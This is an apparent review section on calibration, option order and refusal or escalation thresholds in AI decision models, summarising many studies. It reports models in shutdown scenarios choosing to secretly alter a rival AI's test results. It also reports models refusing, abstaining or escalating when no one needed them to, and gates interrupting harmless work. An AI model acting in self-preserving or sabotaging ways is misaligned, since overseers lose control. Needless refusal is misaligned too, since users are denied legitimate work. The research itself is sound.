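Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, show that a developer who checks a decision model by repeating the same request learns little about the effect of option order. They tested two versions of Jev, twelve open models built to imitate it and six text-generating language models on 1,700 difficult questions about academic subjects and law. Each model answered every question eight times with the options in their original order. It also answered with the options in seven other orders, for a total of eight orders including the original.

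When the options stayed in the same order, the twelve imitations gave the same answer all eight times on 92% to 100% of the questions. Of the questions they got right at first, they later got at most 1.3% wrong. When the order changed across the eight presentations, they got 23% to 64% of those questions wrong at least once. One of them, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, never changed an answer when the order was fixed, but reordering led it to miss 23% of the questions it had first got right. Jev missed about 9% of such questions when the order was fixed and 27% to 28% when it changed.

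Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, Jev 1.14 changed 409 of its 1,700 answers (24%), but its score rose by only seven questions. It changed 113 correct answers to wrong ones, 120 wrong answers to correct ones, and 176 wrong answers to different wrong ones. The 24% flip rate is far above the 5.3% that Huang and colleagues measured for Jev 1.13. A likely reason is that Song's questions were harder, since Jev was right about half the time in Song's study and 81% of the time in Huang's.

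Text-generating models were not consistently better or worse than Jev at keeping correct answers when the options were reordered. GPT-6.1-sol kept 89% of its initially correct answers through every order, Jev kept 72% to 73%, and GLM-5.3-Flash kept 52%. The text-generating models reasoned somewhat before answering and differed from Jev in training and interface, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing directly from a list.

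Song and colleagues also report that Jev changed its answer on about 21% of legal questions with four options and on 68% to 74% of those with 32. These were different questions, so the ones with longer lists may have been harder. The experiments by Huang and colleagues are better evidence about the effect of length because they added options to the same questions.

Suppose the office assistant's model refuses the contract request in eight identical calls. The developer then adds "book a meeting room" to the top of the list, and the model complies in eight more calls. Random variation is unlikely to explain the change, because the model answered consistently within each set. But the developer still can't conclude that the new action itself caused the change, because adding it also moved "refuse" from second place to third, and that move alone might have changed the answer.

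## Lists with no right action, or several

In the classification tests described so far, each list had exactly one correct option, but a list of actions may have none or several. If an employee asks the office assistant to forward a contract but leaves out the address, neither complying nor refusing is right, because the assistant should ask for the address. For another request, the company might accept either a refusal or an escalation.

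Normalisation makes the probabilities add up to one in all these cases, but the total only makes sense if exactly one option is right. To see why, take a batch of requests with the same option list. For each option, subtract the share of requests for which it is right from its average probability. Adding up the results over all the options gives

Σ (average probability − share right) = 1 − m

where m is the average number of right options per request. If no option is ever right, m is 0, and the probabilities are too high by a total of 100 percentage points, however the model divides them. If two options are always right, they are too low by the same total. A model's probabilities can match the frequencies for every option only if m is 1.

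### When every listed option is wrong

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions on three tasks. In the first, the model chose the software tools a request needed. In the second, it chose the passages that supported the answer to a question. In the third, it read the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and chose which of ten articles of the human rights convention had been violated. Nearly all the lists had ten options.

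Munot then built lists with no correct option. Some contained options taken at random from other examples and unrelated to the request. Others kept the example's own wrong options, which were usually more plausible. For the legal task, Munot used the 153 cases in which none of the ten articles had been violated. Munot added "none of the above" to some of the lists. Each cell in the table gives the results for Jev, d1 and Luna, in that order.

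| Options on the list | Average top probability, no fallback | Chose "none of the above" when listed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tools | 0.78 / 0.74 / 0.79 | 95% / 98% / 93% |
| Unrelated passages | 0.58 / 0.49 / 0.71 | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| The example's own wrong tools | 0.80 / 0.77 / 0.78 | not reported |
| The example's own wrong passages | 0.61 / 0.67 / 0.65 | 84% / 88% / 79% |
| Articles, none violated | 0.83 / 0.87 / 0.87 | 37% / 7% / 17% |

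On the legal cases, the models gave an average probability of 0.83 or more to an article that had not been violated, whereas a model with no preference among ten options would give each 0.10. Software that acts on answers with a probability above 0.7 would act on many of these wrong answers. Software therefore can't rely on a low top probability to show that the right option is missing.

The same models were well calibrated on legal cases with exactly one violated article, where their expected calibration error was 1 to 3 percentage points. Good calibration on lists with one right option therefore does not carry over to lists with none. Suppose a tenth of an assistant's requests have no right action on the list, and the model gives its top choice an average probability of 0.83 on them. Those requests alone would push average confidence about 8 points above accuracy.

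A fallback option works well when the other options are obviously irrelevant. The legal cases are harder, probably because several articles can look relevant and deciding that none was violated requires a close reading of the facts. A doubtful request to an office assistant is more like the legal cases than the cases with unrelated tools, because complying and refusing will both seem plausible, so the fallback may fail most often on the requests where it is needed.

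The percentages in the last column cover only lists for which "none of the above" was correct. A model that always chose it would score 100%, so the column does not show how often the models would choose it when a listed option was right. The percentages also do not apply directly to "escalate", because escalating is an action that can be right or wrong in itself, while "none of the above" is a claim about the other options.

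### Uncertainty that a two-way choice hides

A model's choice between two options can hide its doubt, even if one of them must be right. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) tests this with Sys1Cal-v1, a set of 365 true-or-false questions whose exact probabilities are known. One question describes a collection of 800 "zors" and 200 "nifs" and asks whether an object drawn at random is a zor, so the correct probability of "true" is 0.8.

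Porcedda asked Jev each question ten times in each of three forms. The yes/no answers were off from the correct probability by 0.08 on average. Answers to a Score question with ten levels, from "completely false" to "completely true", were off by 0.11 when Porcedda converted the average level to a number between 0 and 1. Answers to a Choice question with the options "True" and "False" were off by 0.24, and usually gave "True" too high a probability.

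Porcedda's explanation is that Jev leaves part of the probability unresolved. The Choice question has no place for that part, so Jev drops it and normalises the rest. Porcedda did not offer Jev an "unknown" option, but inferred the unresolved part from the Score answers with a fitted formula:

u = s^0.530 × (1 − s)^1.011

Here s is the average Score answer, which the formula treats as the probability of "true", and u is the unresolved part. In Porcedda's worked example, s is 0.400 and the formula gives 0.367 for u, which leaves 0.233 for "false". Excluding the unresolved part raises the probability of "true" to 0.400 / (0.400 + 0.233), or 0.632.

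Normalisation raises the probability of "True" from 0.400 to 0.632, which makes it look more likely than not. With the penalties Porcedda assigns to errors and to asking a person, the software acts as if the statement were true at 0.632 and as if it were false at 0.400. If it keeps the unresolved part separate, it hands the decision to a person.

If an office list offered only comply and refuse, a caller who saw a probability of 0.632 for comply could not tell whether the model clearly leaned towards complying or had left more than a third of the total undecided.

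The evidence for a hidden third part is indirect. The formula accounts for 83% of the variation in Jev's Choice probabilities, and reversing it reduces their average error from 0.24 to 0.12. But Porcedda fitted the formula and checked the correction on the same dataset. The curve could also be explained by Jev's Choice answers making the probabilities more extreme and leaning towards "True". Multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 and adding 1.25 nats gives almost the same results as Porcedda's formula, with no unresolved part. In the worked example, this turns 0.400 into 0.655, while Porcedda's formula gives 0.632.

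Porcedda says the results indicate a hidden third value but do not prove it. Adding "cannot tell" to the list would test for it more directly. If Jev gave that option a probability close to the formula's prediction, the first explanation would gain support. Even then, the legal cases suggest that a model might not use such an option when it should.

### Predicting the answers after an option is removed

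Li and Chen (2026), in *JevCascade*, tested whether a model's recorded probabilities for a long list of options could predict its accuracy on a shorter one, which would save developers from testing the model again. They used the simplest method, which was to delete the removed options from the recorded answers, normalise the remaining probabilities and take the highest as the predicted choice. They then compared the predicted accuracy with the accuracy they measured on the shorter list.

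Li and Chen tested predictions for 91 changes to lists, using six families of open decision models. They report that the predictions were usually within 4.2 percentage points of the measured accuracy, with one exception that was off by 5.2 points. The predictions for one family, Open-Jev, matched exactly. Jev itself was not tested.

The headline figure does not cover lists of the model's own top candidates. Li and Chen took 150 possible purposes for a message and kept only those that Kev-0.8B, a small version of Kev, found most probable. The predicted accuracy was too high by 9.8 points with two options, 14.2 with three and 2.0 with thirty. On random lists of the same sizes, the predictions were within about one point. A list of comply, refuse and escalate is short and its options are close in probability, so the errors for two and three top candidates are the better guide to it.

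These errors are also hard to reconcile with the near-constant odds that Rajput and colleagues measured in Kev-4B. If Kev gave each option a fixed score, the method would make no errors. Yet Li and Chen found that the method overestimated the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Kev by 5.4 points on lists of 15 close rivals. The two teams may have used different versions of Kev or different wordings, or the close rivals may reveal an influence between options that Rajput and colleagues' lists did not.

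A correct prediction of overall accuracy may not reveal changes in individual answers, just as overall accuracy itself did not when Song and colleagues reversed Jev's options. Li and Chen describe the method as needing no labelled data, but this is true only of predicting which option will come first. Predicting accuracy requires the correct answers, to count how often that option is correct.

The method's average error rose from 1.3 to 21.0 percentage points when Li and Chen predicted accuracy from the probability of the correct label instead of from the top choice. A developer could use old answers to estimate which action the model will usually rank first on a shorter list, but not how often that action will be right.

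Munot compared the probabilities more directly, using lists with at least two correct options. Munot removed the correct option with the highest probability, sent the list again and recorded the probability of the next correct option. On the tool task, Jev gave that option an average probability of 0.11 before the removal and 0.71 after it. So a correct option often had a low probability on the first list only because another correct option had most of the probability.

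Normalisation predicted most of this rise. Munot checked the prediction on lists where the remaining options together had a probability of at least 0.1, and the average prediction was off by 0.01 to 0.13, depending on the model and task. The largest error was on Jev's passages, where normalisation predicted 0.80 and Jev returned 0.67. With a threshold of 0.7, that error would change what the software does. For Luna on the tool task, the prediction was too low, at 0.40 compared with a measured 0.49.

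Munot's small average errors do not conflict with the 21.0-point difference Li and Chen found, because Munot compared two probabilities, while Li and Chen compared a probability with accuracy. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions, as they did when Rajput and colleagues added unrelated labels to Jev's lists.

The effect of removing an option is harder to judge when the question asks for an opinion. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, tests language models on questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. The benchmark scores each listed answer, normalises the scores and compares them with the distribution of people's answers, so no single answer is correct. If a researcher removed an answer such as "rather important" and normalised people's old answers, they would be assuming that the people who chose it would split among the remaining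 answers in the same proportions as everyone else. Normalising involves the same assumption about requests that the assistant can no longer escalate. Those people might instead mostly move to the neighbouring answer, "very important", and only a new survey with the shorter list could show whether they would.

### Refusals from outside the list

Decision models can normally return only the listed options, but GPT-6 Luna Decisions can also refuse to answer, in which case it returns no probabilities and no reason. In Munot's study, it refused 46% of the 31,435 lists of random options, counting those with and without "none of the above". Its results in the table above therefore cover only the lists it answered. Jev and d1 answered every list.

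To find out why Luna had refused one list of passages, Munot sent it again seven times, each with a different change. Luna answered when Munot changed the question to one that a passage fitted, when he added a passage that fitted the original question, and when he added "none of the above". Luna seems to have refused because nothing on the list fitted, although this is evidence from only one list. Such refusals would be useful if they were consistent, but Luna also answered thousands of lists with no right option, often with high confidence. Software that expects a probability for every option also has to handle a reply that contains none.

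Models that generate text can more easily give an answer that isn't on the list. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 such models 1,000 invented scenarios in which an AI system faces shutdown. Each scenario offered a safe choice, which followed law and ethics but might lead to the shutdown, and a risky one, such as secretly altering a competing AI's test results. "Refuse" was not among the choices, but models could still decline to choose.

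Thirteen of the 20 models declined in at most 0.4% of cases. Claude Opus 4.1 declined in 32%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 68% and GPT-oss-120B in 99.6%. The prompt also asked each model for a public line of thought and a hidden one, with a choice in each. Some models may have declined because they would not reveal hidden thoughts, as Lu and colleagues suspect of a version of GPT-5 that they excluded, so the refusal rates do not measure how often the models objected to the two choices.

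In its public answers, Claude Sonnet 4 made the safe choice in 29.4% of cases and the risky one in 2.7%. Excluding refusals, it chose safely 92% of the time, but the scenarios it declined may have differed from those it answered. The same calculation gives 80% for GPT-oss-120B, but from only about five answers per 1,000. Lu and colleagues conclude that it is uncertain what the models that often refuse would do if they had to choose.

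When Lu and colleagues removed the choices from the prompt, the models still came up with risky actions at similarly high rates. A decision model limited to a fixed list cannot invent actions, which is a safety advantage.

Refusals can also disappear in the software around a model. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) adapted the psychologist Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. Eleven language models played the teacher, and an experimenter told them to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks using buttons numbered 1 to 12. The learner and the experimenter were scripted, and nobody received a shock.

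The models had to start each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE", so refusing was on the list. When a model refused in the right format, the experimenter urged it to continue, up to five times in a trial. If it still refused, the trial ended. When a reply was in the wrong format, the software discarded it and asked again, and it ended the trial after too many invalid replies in a row.

Some models often broke the format. Between 33% and 62% of gpt-oss-120b's replies were invalid, depending on the condition, while Qwen2.5-7B never gave an invalid reply. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of the invalid replies were refusals in the model's own words, but they have not checked this systematically. They report that a model could refuse, have its refusal discarded, and then press the button on a retry.

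Discarding invalid replies and retrying has the same effect as normalisation. Suppose that on each attempt a model writes "PRESSED" with probability 0.30, "REFUSE" in the right format with probability 0.10, and a refusal in its own words with probability 0.60. If the attempts are independent and the software retries until it gets a valid reply, the model will press the button, and be recorded as complying, with probability 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 0.75, even though it refuses on 70% of attempts.

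A limit on retries changes the result. If the software allows three attempts in total and counts three invalid replies as a refusal, the recorded probability of compliance is 0.30 × (1 + 0.60 + 0.36), or 0.59. In this example, the limit changes the apparent rate of compliance by 16 percentage points, although the model is the same. A log of only valid replies would omit both the cause and the refusals.

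### When several actions are acceptable

When a list has more than one right option, decision models tend to give most of the probability to one of them. One of Munot's questions is whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. The models were instructed to choose every passage that supports the answer. Two of the ten passages are needed, one with Rubin's date of birth and one with Sharapova's. Jev gave Rubin's passage a probability of 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07, and the other two models also gave Rubin's more than 0.90.

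A difference of this kind is not always a mistake, because one right option can be more relevant than another. To rule this out, Munot made lists of five copies of a correct option. The services reject duplicate names, so each copy was named with a random identifier. Munot also rotated each list so that every copy appeared once in every position. A model with no preference would choose each copy with probability 0.20. The table shows the results for tools, passages and legal articles, in that order.

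| | Jev | d1 | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the most and least probable right options, in percentage points | 74 / 60 / 58 | 55 / 55 / 57 | 55 / 57 / 61 |
| Gap between the most and least probable of five copies, in percentage points | 18 / 26 / 17 | 77 / 69 / 37 | 79 / 75 / 51 |
| Lists on which the first copy came top | 36% / 66% / 10% | 98% / 98% / 97% | 98% / 98% / 76% |

Neither Luce's rule nor elimination by aspects can explain the gaps between copies, since both give identical options equal shares. Noise would produce some gap between the highest and lowest copies, but it would not make the first copy rank highest in 98% of lists. When the options are equally good, position almost entirely determines which one d1 and Luna favor. Jev favored the positions more evenly, although its preference changed with the task. On the legal lists, the last copy ranked highest 56% of the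 time.

An ordinary test of option order can miss this effect. When Munot moved the only correct tool from first place to tenth, d1's accuracy changed by only 4 percentage points. The model could tell that tool from the others regardless of position, whereas copies differ only in position. A developer who checks the order on clear-cut requests may therefore wrongly conclude that it won't matter when two actions are acceptable.

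The uneven shares also make it hard to select all the right options with a threshold. TypeSafe's documentation for Jev includes an example that selects every option with a probability of at least 0.25. Munot looked for the single threshold that most often selected all the right options and no wrong ones. The best thresholds were between 0.02 and 0.08, and they selected exactly the right set for only 34% to 64% of the examples. These percentages are optimistic because Munot chose the thresholds on the same examples.

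The models ranked the options better than the threshold results suggest. They placed every right option above every wrong one in 52% to 85% of lists. But in 28% to 50% of those correctly ranked lists, at least one right option had less than an even share of the probability (usually 0.10).

If each option gets its own yes/no question, the probabilities no longer have to add up to 1, so two right options could both get a probability close to 1. But the yes/no questions did worse than the list in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. With the best threshold, they identified exactly the right set of options in 24% to 54% of the examples. They did better than the list only for d1 on the legal cases, where they raised the share from 48% to 54%.

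Suppose the company accepts either refusing or escalating the contract request, but not complying. The model returns 0.48 for refuse, 0.42 for escalate and 0.10 for comply. No single action reaches the threshold of 0.7, although the two acceptable actions total 0.90. To decide whether forwarding the contract is safe, the software should use that total or, equivalently, the probability of comply. If it requires 0.7 for a single action, it will treat a split between two acceptable actions as doubt about whether to comply.

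Another model might return 0.90 for refuse and 0.07 for escalate. Escalating could still be right, because Munot's models often gave a right option a small share when another took most of the total. If a model rates refusing and escalating about equally and tends to choose whichever is listed first, swapping them could turn most of its refusals into escalations. Every decision would still be acceptable, but far more requests would reach the staff. Refusing and escalating are less alike than Munot's copies, and nobody appears to have measured how strongly position affects the choice between them.

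The developer could also replace the two actions with a single option, "do not forward automatically". This is worth testing first, because a shorter list may do worse than keeping both actions and having software combine them afterwards. In a related test, Li and Chen merged labels with nearly the same meaning in a list of message purposes. Converting the model's old answers to the merged labels raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, but when they asked the model again with the merged list, accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with the converted answers. Keeping both actions also lets the developer see which one the model preferred.

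Having two acceptable actions also changes what it means for a refusal to be overconfident. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to refusing and 0.40 to escalating on each of 100 requests where both are acceptable. Refusing is acceptable all 100 times, so 0.60 is 40 percentage points too low as an estimate of how often it is acceptable. But if the answer key allows only one action per request and its writer always marks escalate, every refusal counts as wrong, and the same 0.60 appears to be 60 points too high.

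## Measuring whether refusals are overconfident

With an answer key, a developer can compare a model's stated probabilities with how often its decisions were right. This comparison usually pools all the model's decisions, which can hide a large mismatch in its refusals.

### Calibration for one action

Suppose an office assistant handles 1,000 requests and gives its chosen action a probability of 0.9 every time. Staff later check the decisions against company policy.

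| | Decisions | Stated probability | Right | Share right | Stated probability is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 200 | 0.90 | 140 | 70% | 20 points too high |
| Comply | 800 | 0.90 | 760 | 95% | 5 points too low |
| Both | 1,000 | 0.90 | 900 | 90% | exactly right |

The refusals are overconfident by 20 percentage points and the compliances are underconfident by 5. Because there are four times as many compliances, the errors cancel out and the decisions look perfectly calibrated overall.

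Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual pooled score, has the same blind spot. A tester sorts the decisions into bins by stated probability, measures the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, with the sum taken over every bin b

N is the number of decisions, n_b is the number in bin b, accuracy_b is the share of decisions in that bin that were right, and confidence_b is the average stated probability for those decisions. Here all 1,000 decisions fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.90, so the ECE is 0.

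The per-action version applies the same formula to the refusals alone:

ECE_refuse = Σ (n_b,refuse / N_refuse) × |warranted_b − confidence_b|

where warranted_b is the share of the refusals in bin b that were warranted. This gives 0.20 for refusing, and the equivalent formula gives 0.05 for complying. Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, the tester should also report whether the stated probability was too high or too low.

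ECE_refuse covers only the requests that the model refused. A tester can also take the probability of "refuse" on every request, including those the model complied with, and compare it with the share of requests that warrant refusal. Software that compares this probability with a threshold needs this broader check, because refusing may not have been the model's top choice for some requests near the threshold. The check requires more work because someone also has to label the requests the model complied with.

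The labels have to match the option list in use. In the earlier example of 100 requests, 30 warranted refusal with "escalate" on the list and 50 without it. A model that gave "refuse" an average probability of 0.50 on the shorter list would be right on average, but it would appear overconfident by 20 percentage points if the tester reused the labels from the longer list. The tester therefore has to relabel every request for which a removed action was right, and look for requests that an added action now suits best.

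Detecting overconfidence also requires enough refusals. If 140 of 200 refusals are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 64% to 76%, clearly below the model's 90% confidence. If 14 of 20 are right, the interval runs from roughly 50% to 90%, which is too wide to rule out good calibration. If an assistant refuses only 2% of requests, collecting 200 refusals takes about 10,000 requests.

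### Thresholds from costs

Whether a 20-point error matters depends on what the software does with the probability. Suppose the company sets the cost of wrongful compliance at 100, the cost of wrongful refusal at 10, and the cost of an escalation at 2, for the reviewer's time. Right decisions cost nothing, and the reviewer always decides correctly. If r is the probability that the request warrants refusal instead of compliance, the expected costs are:

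- comply: 100 × r
- refuse: 10 × (1 − r)
- escalate: 2

Complying has a lower expected loss than escalating if r is below 0.02, and refusing does if r is above 0.80. Between those values, the software should escalate. If it can't escalate, it should refuse when 100 × r exceeds 10 × (1 − r), which is when r is above 10/110, or about 0.09.

The software refused 200 requests with a stated probability of 0.9 that refusing was warranted. At that probability, each refusal would have an expected loss of 1, which is lower than the loss of 2 from escalating. But only 70% of these refusals were warranted, so the actual expected loss was 3, and escalating would have been better. The 60 wrongful refusals caused a total loss of 600, whereas sending all 200 requests to a reviewer would have caused a loss of 400.

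At night, when nobody can review requests, the same overconfidence doesn't affect the decision. Both 0.9 and 0.7 are far above the 0.09 threshold, so the software should refuse either way. The overconfidence also wouldn't affect the decision if escalating carried a loss of 5, because the software should then escalate only between 0.05 and 0.50, and both probabilities are above that range. Once the loss from escalating exceeds about 9.1, another action always has a lower expected loss. A developer who adds or removes "escalate" therefore has to reconsider the thresholds and how accurate the probabilities need to be.

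The value r can differ from the probability of "refuse" on a list that includes "escalate". For the contract request, "refuse" had a probability of 0.60 on that list, but r could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80, depending on how the probability of "escalate" would split between complying and refusing if there were no reviewer. The cost rule favors escalating throughout that range, except at 0.80, where escalating and refusing tie, even though "refuse" has the highest probability. To apply the rule, the developer could ask the model to choose between complying and refusing, then use code to decide whether to escalate. This two-way question needs its own calibration test, partly because a forced choice can hide the model's uncertainty.

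The rule has a general form, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive for automated decisions. Software should act on a decision only if the probability that it is right is at least

1 − (cost of escalating / cost of a wrong action)

This gives a threshold of 1 − 2/10, or 0.80, for refusing and 1 − 2/100, or 0.98, for complying. The threshold for complying is the same as requiring r to be at most 0.02. They also prove that a constant bias in the probabilities raises the expected loss, and that a larger bias raises it more. If the stated probability is always 0.20 too high, software with a threshold of 0.80 starts refusing when the true probability is only 0.60.

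### The hidden thresholds of language models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tested when language models escalate if nobody gives them a threshold. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers labelled a comment toxic. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The prompt usually included a statistic indicating how accurate the prediction was likely to be, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

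From these choices, the researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same family. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B it was above 100%, meaning that the fitted line predicted more escalations than actions even at perfect accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong, because the prompt did not mention costs. But a company that replaced one model with another could get many more or many fewer escalations without changing its option list.

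When the researchers left out the statistic, each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred this estimate by finding the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate in the earlier runs. The inferred accuracy was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. This evidence of overconfidence is indirect because the method assumes that a model responds to its own estimate as it does to a statistic in the prompt.

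GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, because its errors on different subjects cancelled out. The inferred figure was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments. The office assistant's errors cancelled out in the same way across actions. A developer may therefore need to check refusals separately for contracts, payments and other kinds of request.

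Stating the costs did not reliably correct the thresholds. In one test, the prompt said that acting on a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold for acting. Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice 64% of the time, compared with 62% without the cost statement, while GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 76%. Also allowing more reasoning raised the figures to 79% for Qwen3.5-9B and 87% for GPT-5-mini. Decision models answer without written reasoning, so putting the cost rule in the code is safer than describing it in the question.

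Older language models had a similar weakness. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous conference submission, tested three models from 2024 on difficult science questions with different rewards and penalties. In one condition, a wrong answer lost a point, while a right answer or a refusal scored zero. The best policy was to refuse every question, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of them. When wrong answers carried no penalty, the models still refused 1% to 2% of questions, although guessing could only raise their scores.

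In one sampled output, a model estimated that it was 95% likely to be right but argued against answering because a wrong answer would lose eight points. A right answer would earn one point, so answering had an expected score of 0.95 − 0.40, or 0.55, compared with zero for refusing. Refusing would have been a mistake even if the 95% was accurate, and calibration tests cannot detect such mistakes because the error is in how the model uses the probability. The researchers found expected-value calculations in only 4 of 100 sampled outputs. When they replaced the science questions with a simple bet on which of four boxes held a prize, they found the calculations in 95 of 100, so the models could do the arithmetic but rarely applied it to harder questions.

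### Unnecessary abstentions

Demir's study of legal citations tested decision models on items that each offered five descriptions of what a court had decided and a sixth option stating that none of them was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the correct description with one from another case. Choosing "none" resembles refusing, because the model declines to cite anything.

The last column of the table follows from the two error rates before it and the number of items of each kind.

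| Model | Cited a case when "none" was right | Chose "none" when a right answer was listed | Share of "none" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% | 55% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 74% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 87% |

Jev was the most cautious model and also abstained unnecessarily most often. Its abstentions were right about 55% of the time. Its pooled ECE of 0.056 suggests fairly good calibration, but does not show whether the probabilities Jev gave its abstentions were also near 0.55 or much higher.

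Demir also trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the same task. One learned to copy Jev's probabilities and the other learned from the correct answers. Their pooled ECEs were almost the same, at 0.025 and 0.023, but the version that copied Jev abstained unnecessarily on 24.6% of the items that had a right answer, compared with 7.2% for the other. A model that is often wrong can still have a low ECE if its probabilities match how often it is right, so a developer who looked only at the ECE would miss this difference.

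The share of abstentions that are warranted also depends on the mix of items. The right answer was missing from 31% of Demir's items. If it were missing from 10% and the error rates stayed the same, 23% of Jev's "none" answers and 73% of pplx-decider's would be right. Similarly, an assistant's refusals could look far more reliable on a test set where a third of requests warrant refusal than they would be in an office where one in fifty does. Testers should therefore draw requests from real use or reweight them to match it.

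Demir compares the models with a penalty score, k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews, where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Jev gave a wrong citation on about 18% of all items and abstained unnecessarily on another 18%. For pplx-decider, the figures were about 26% and 1%. Pplx-decider therefore has the lower penalty if k is below about 2.2, and Jev does if k is above that. Demir knows of no measured value of k for legal research and uses 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations.

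That comparison uses each model's top choice, but a developer could instead set a threshold on the probability of "none". This can work because all four decision models ranked the items fairly well. Given a random item with a right answer and a random item without one, the models gave "none" a higher probability on the item without a right answer between 73% and 89% of the time. Raising the threshold would reduce Jev's unnecessary abstentions but also let through more wrong citations.

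### Confusing refusal with escalation

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) includes all three actions from the office example. Its 2,400 cases come from 600 scenarios based on accident reports and emergency-management records, with four versions of the request in each scenario. In one scenario, a chief pilot tells a pilot to fly passengers at night in a type of aircraft for which the pilot has not completed the required night training. The right action is to refuse, because the pilot is entitled to reject the assignment. If the decision belonged to a higher authority, the pilot should escalate instead.

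Eight language models answered with one word: cooperate, refuse or escalate. In one set-up, the model decided alone. In another, three copies of the model advised on policy, hidden harm and the need for oversight before a fourth copy made the final decision. The table shows results for five of the models, with the lone decision listed first. It also shows results for people, based on the majority vote of three annotators on 600 cases. For cases that warranted refusal, the refusal score is the share the model refused minus the share it escalated.

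| | Accuracy | Unnecessary escalations | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% / 67% | 5% / 24% | 0.83 / 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% / 55% | 7% / 56% | 0.79 / −0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 60% / 48% | 6% / 46% | 0.41 / 0.01 |
| Phi-4 | 69% / 60% | 7% / 42% | 0.64 / 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% / 50% | 0.1% / 8% | 0.50 / 0.91 |
| People | 96% | 0.5% | 0.98 |

The average rate of unnecessary escalation across all eight models rose from 3.8% to 28.3% when the advisers took part. With advisers, Gemini 2.5 Flash escalated 66% of the cases it had refused when deciding alone. The option list and the facts of each case were the same in both set-ups, so the extra escalations came from adding the advisers. A developer who adds advisers and changes the list at the same time could easily blame the list for the advisers' effect.

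The final decision-maker often gave one adviser too much weight. Mistral-Small-24B followed a lone recommendation to escalate 70% of the time, but a lone recommendation to cooperate only 0.2% of the time. Removing the oversight adviser lowered Phi-4's rate of unnecessary escalation from 42% to 23%. These figures come from one run per model, and all eight models are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

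A model can have a high refusal score even if many of its refusals are unwarranted, because the score ignores refusals of requests that the model should have accepted or escalated. A model that refused everything would score 1. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose to 0.91 with advisers while its accuracy stayed at about 50%. It refused at least nine in ten of the cases that warranted refusal, but was right on fewer than a third of the others. Testing for overconfident refusals would require the share of a model's refusals that match the answer key and the probability the model gave each refusal. The models in *DiscernBench* returned no probabilities, so the benchmark measures confusion between actions, not calibration. It also cannot show the effect of adding or removing an action, because all three actions were always listed.

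*DiscernBench* and the cost rule use "escalate" differently. In the benchmark, escalation is right only when someone with more authority has to decide, and the prompt tells models not to escalate just because they are uncertain. Under the cost rule, escalation is right whenever uncertainty makes acting too risky. An assistant that followed the cost rule could therefore look overcautious on *DiscernBench*. The company has to decide which meaning it wants before anyone labels requests, because the choice changes which refusals count as warranted.

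### False alarms across many rules

A system can also refuse too often when it checks each action against many rules. Beno (2026) tested this in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, using a gate that reviews the actions of AI programming assistants. The gate uses a decision model to answer a separate yes/no question about each rule, such as whether the action permanently deletes data. If the probability of "yes" is at least 0.5 for any question, the gate blocks the action or prompts the user. Beno works for the company that makes the gate.

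With a one-sentence definition for each of 23 rules, Jev interrupted 77 of 252 harmless actions, or 30.6%. Yet when the right answer to an individual question was no, Jev answered yes only 2.5% of the time. These errors add up because a single false alarm interrupts an action. If the errors were independent and equally common on every action, they would interrupt 44% of harmless actions. The actual figure was lower, probably in part because several false alarms often fell on the same action.

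Unlike adding an option to a normalised list, adding a rule to such a gate does not lower the probabilities of the other rules. It can still increase unnecessary refusals, because each new rule can raise false alarms. Every rule could have a low error rate when tested separately, while the gate as a whole interrupts nearly a third of harmless work.

After Beno clarified each definition with examples and counterexamples, Jev's interruptions fell to 12 of the 252 harmless actions (4.8%), and the share of hazards it detected rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. Raising the threshold would also have reduced the interruptions, but it could not have improved detection. For an office assistant, a comparable definition of "refuse" might list sending a client's contract to a private address as an example and sending it to the client as a counterexample.

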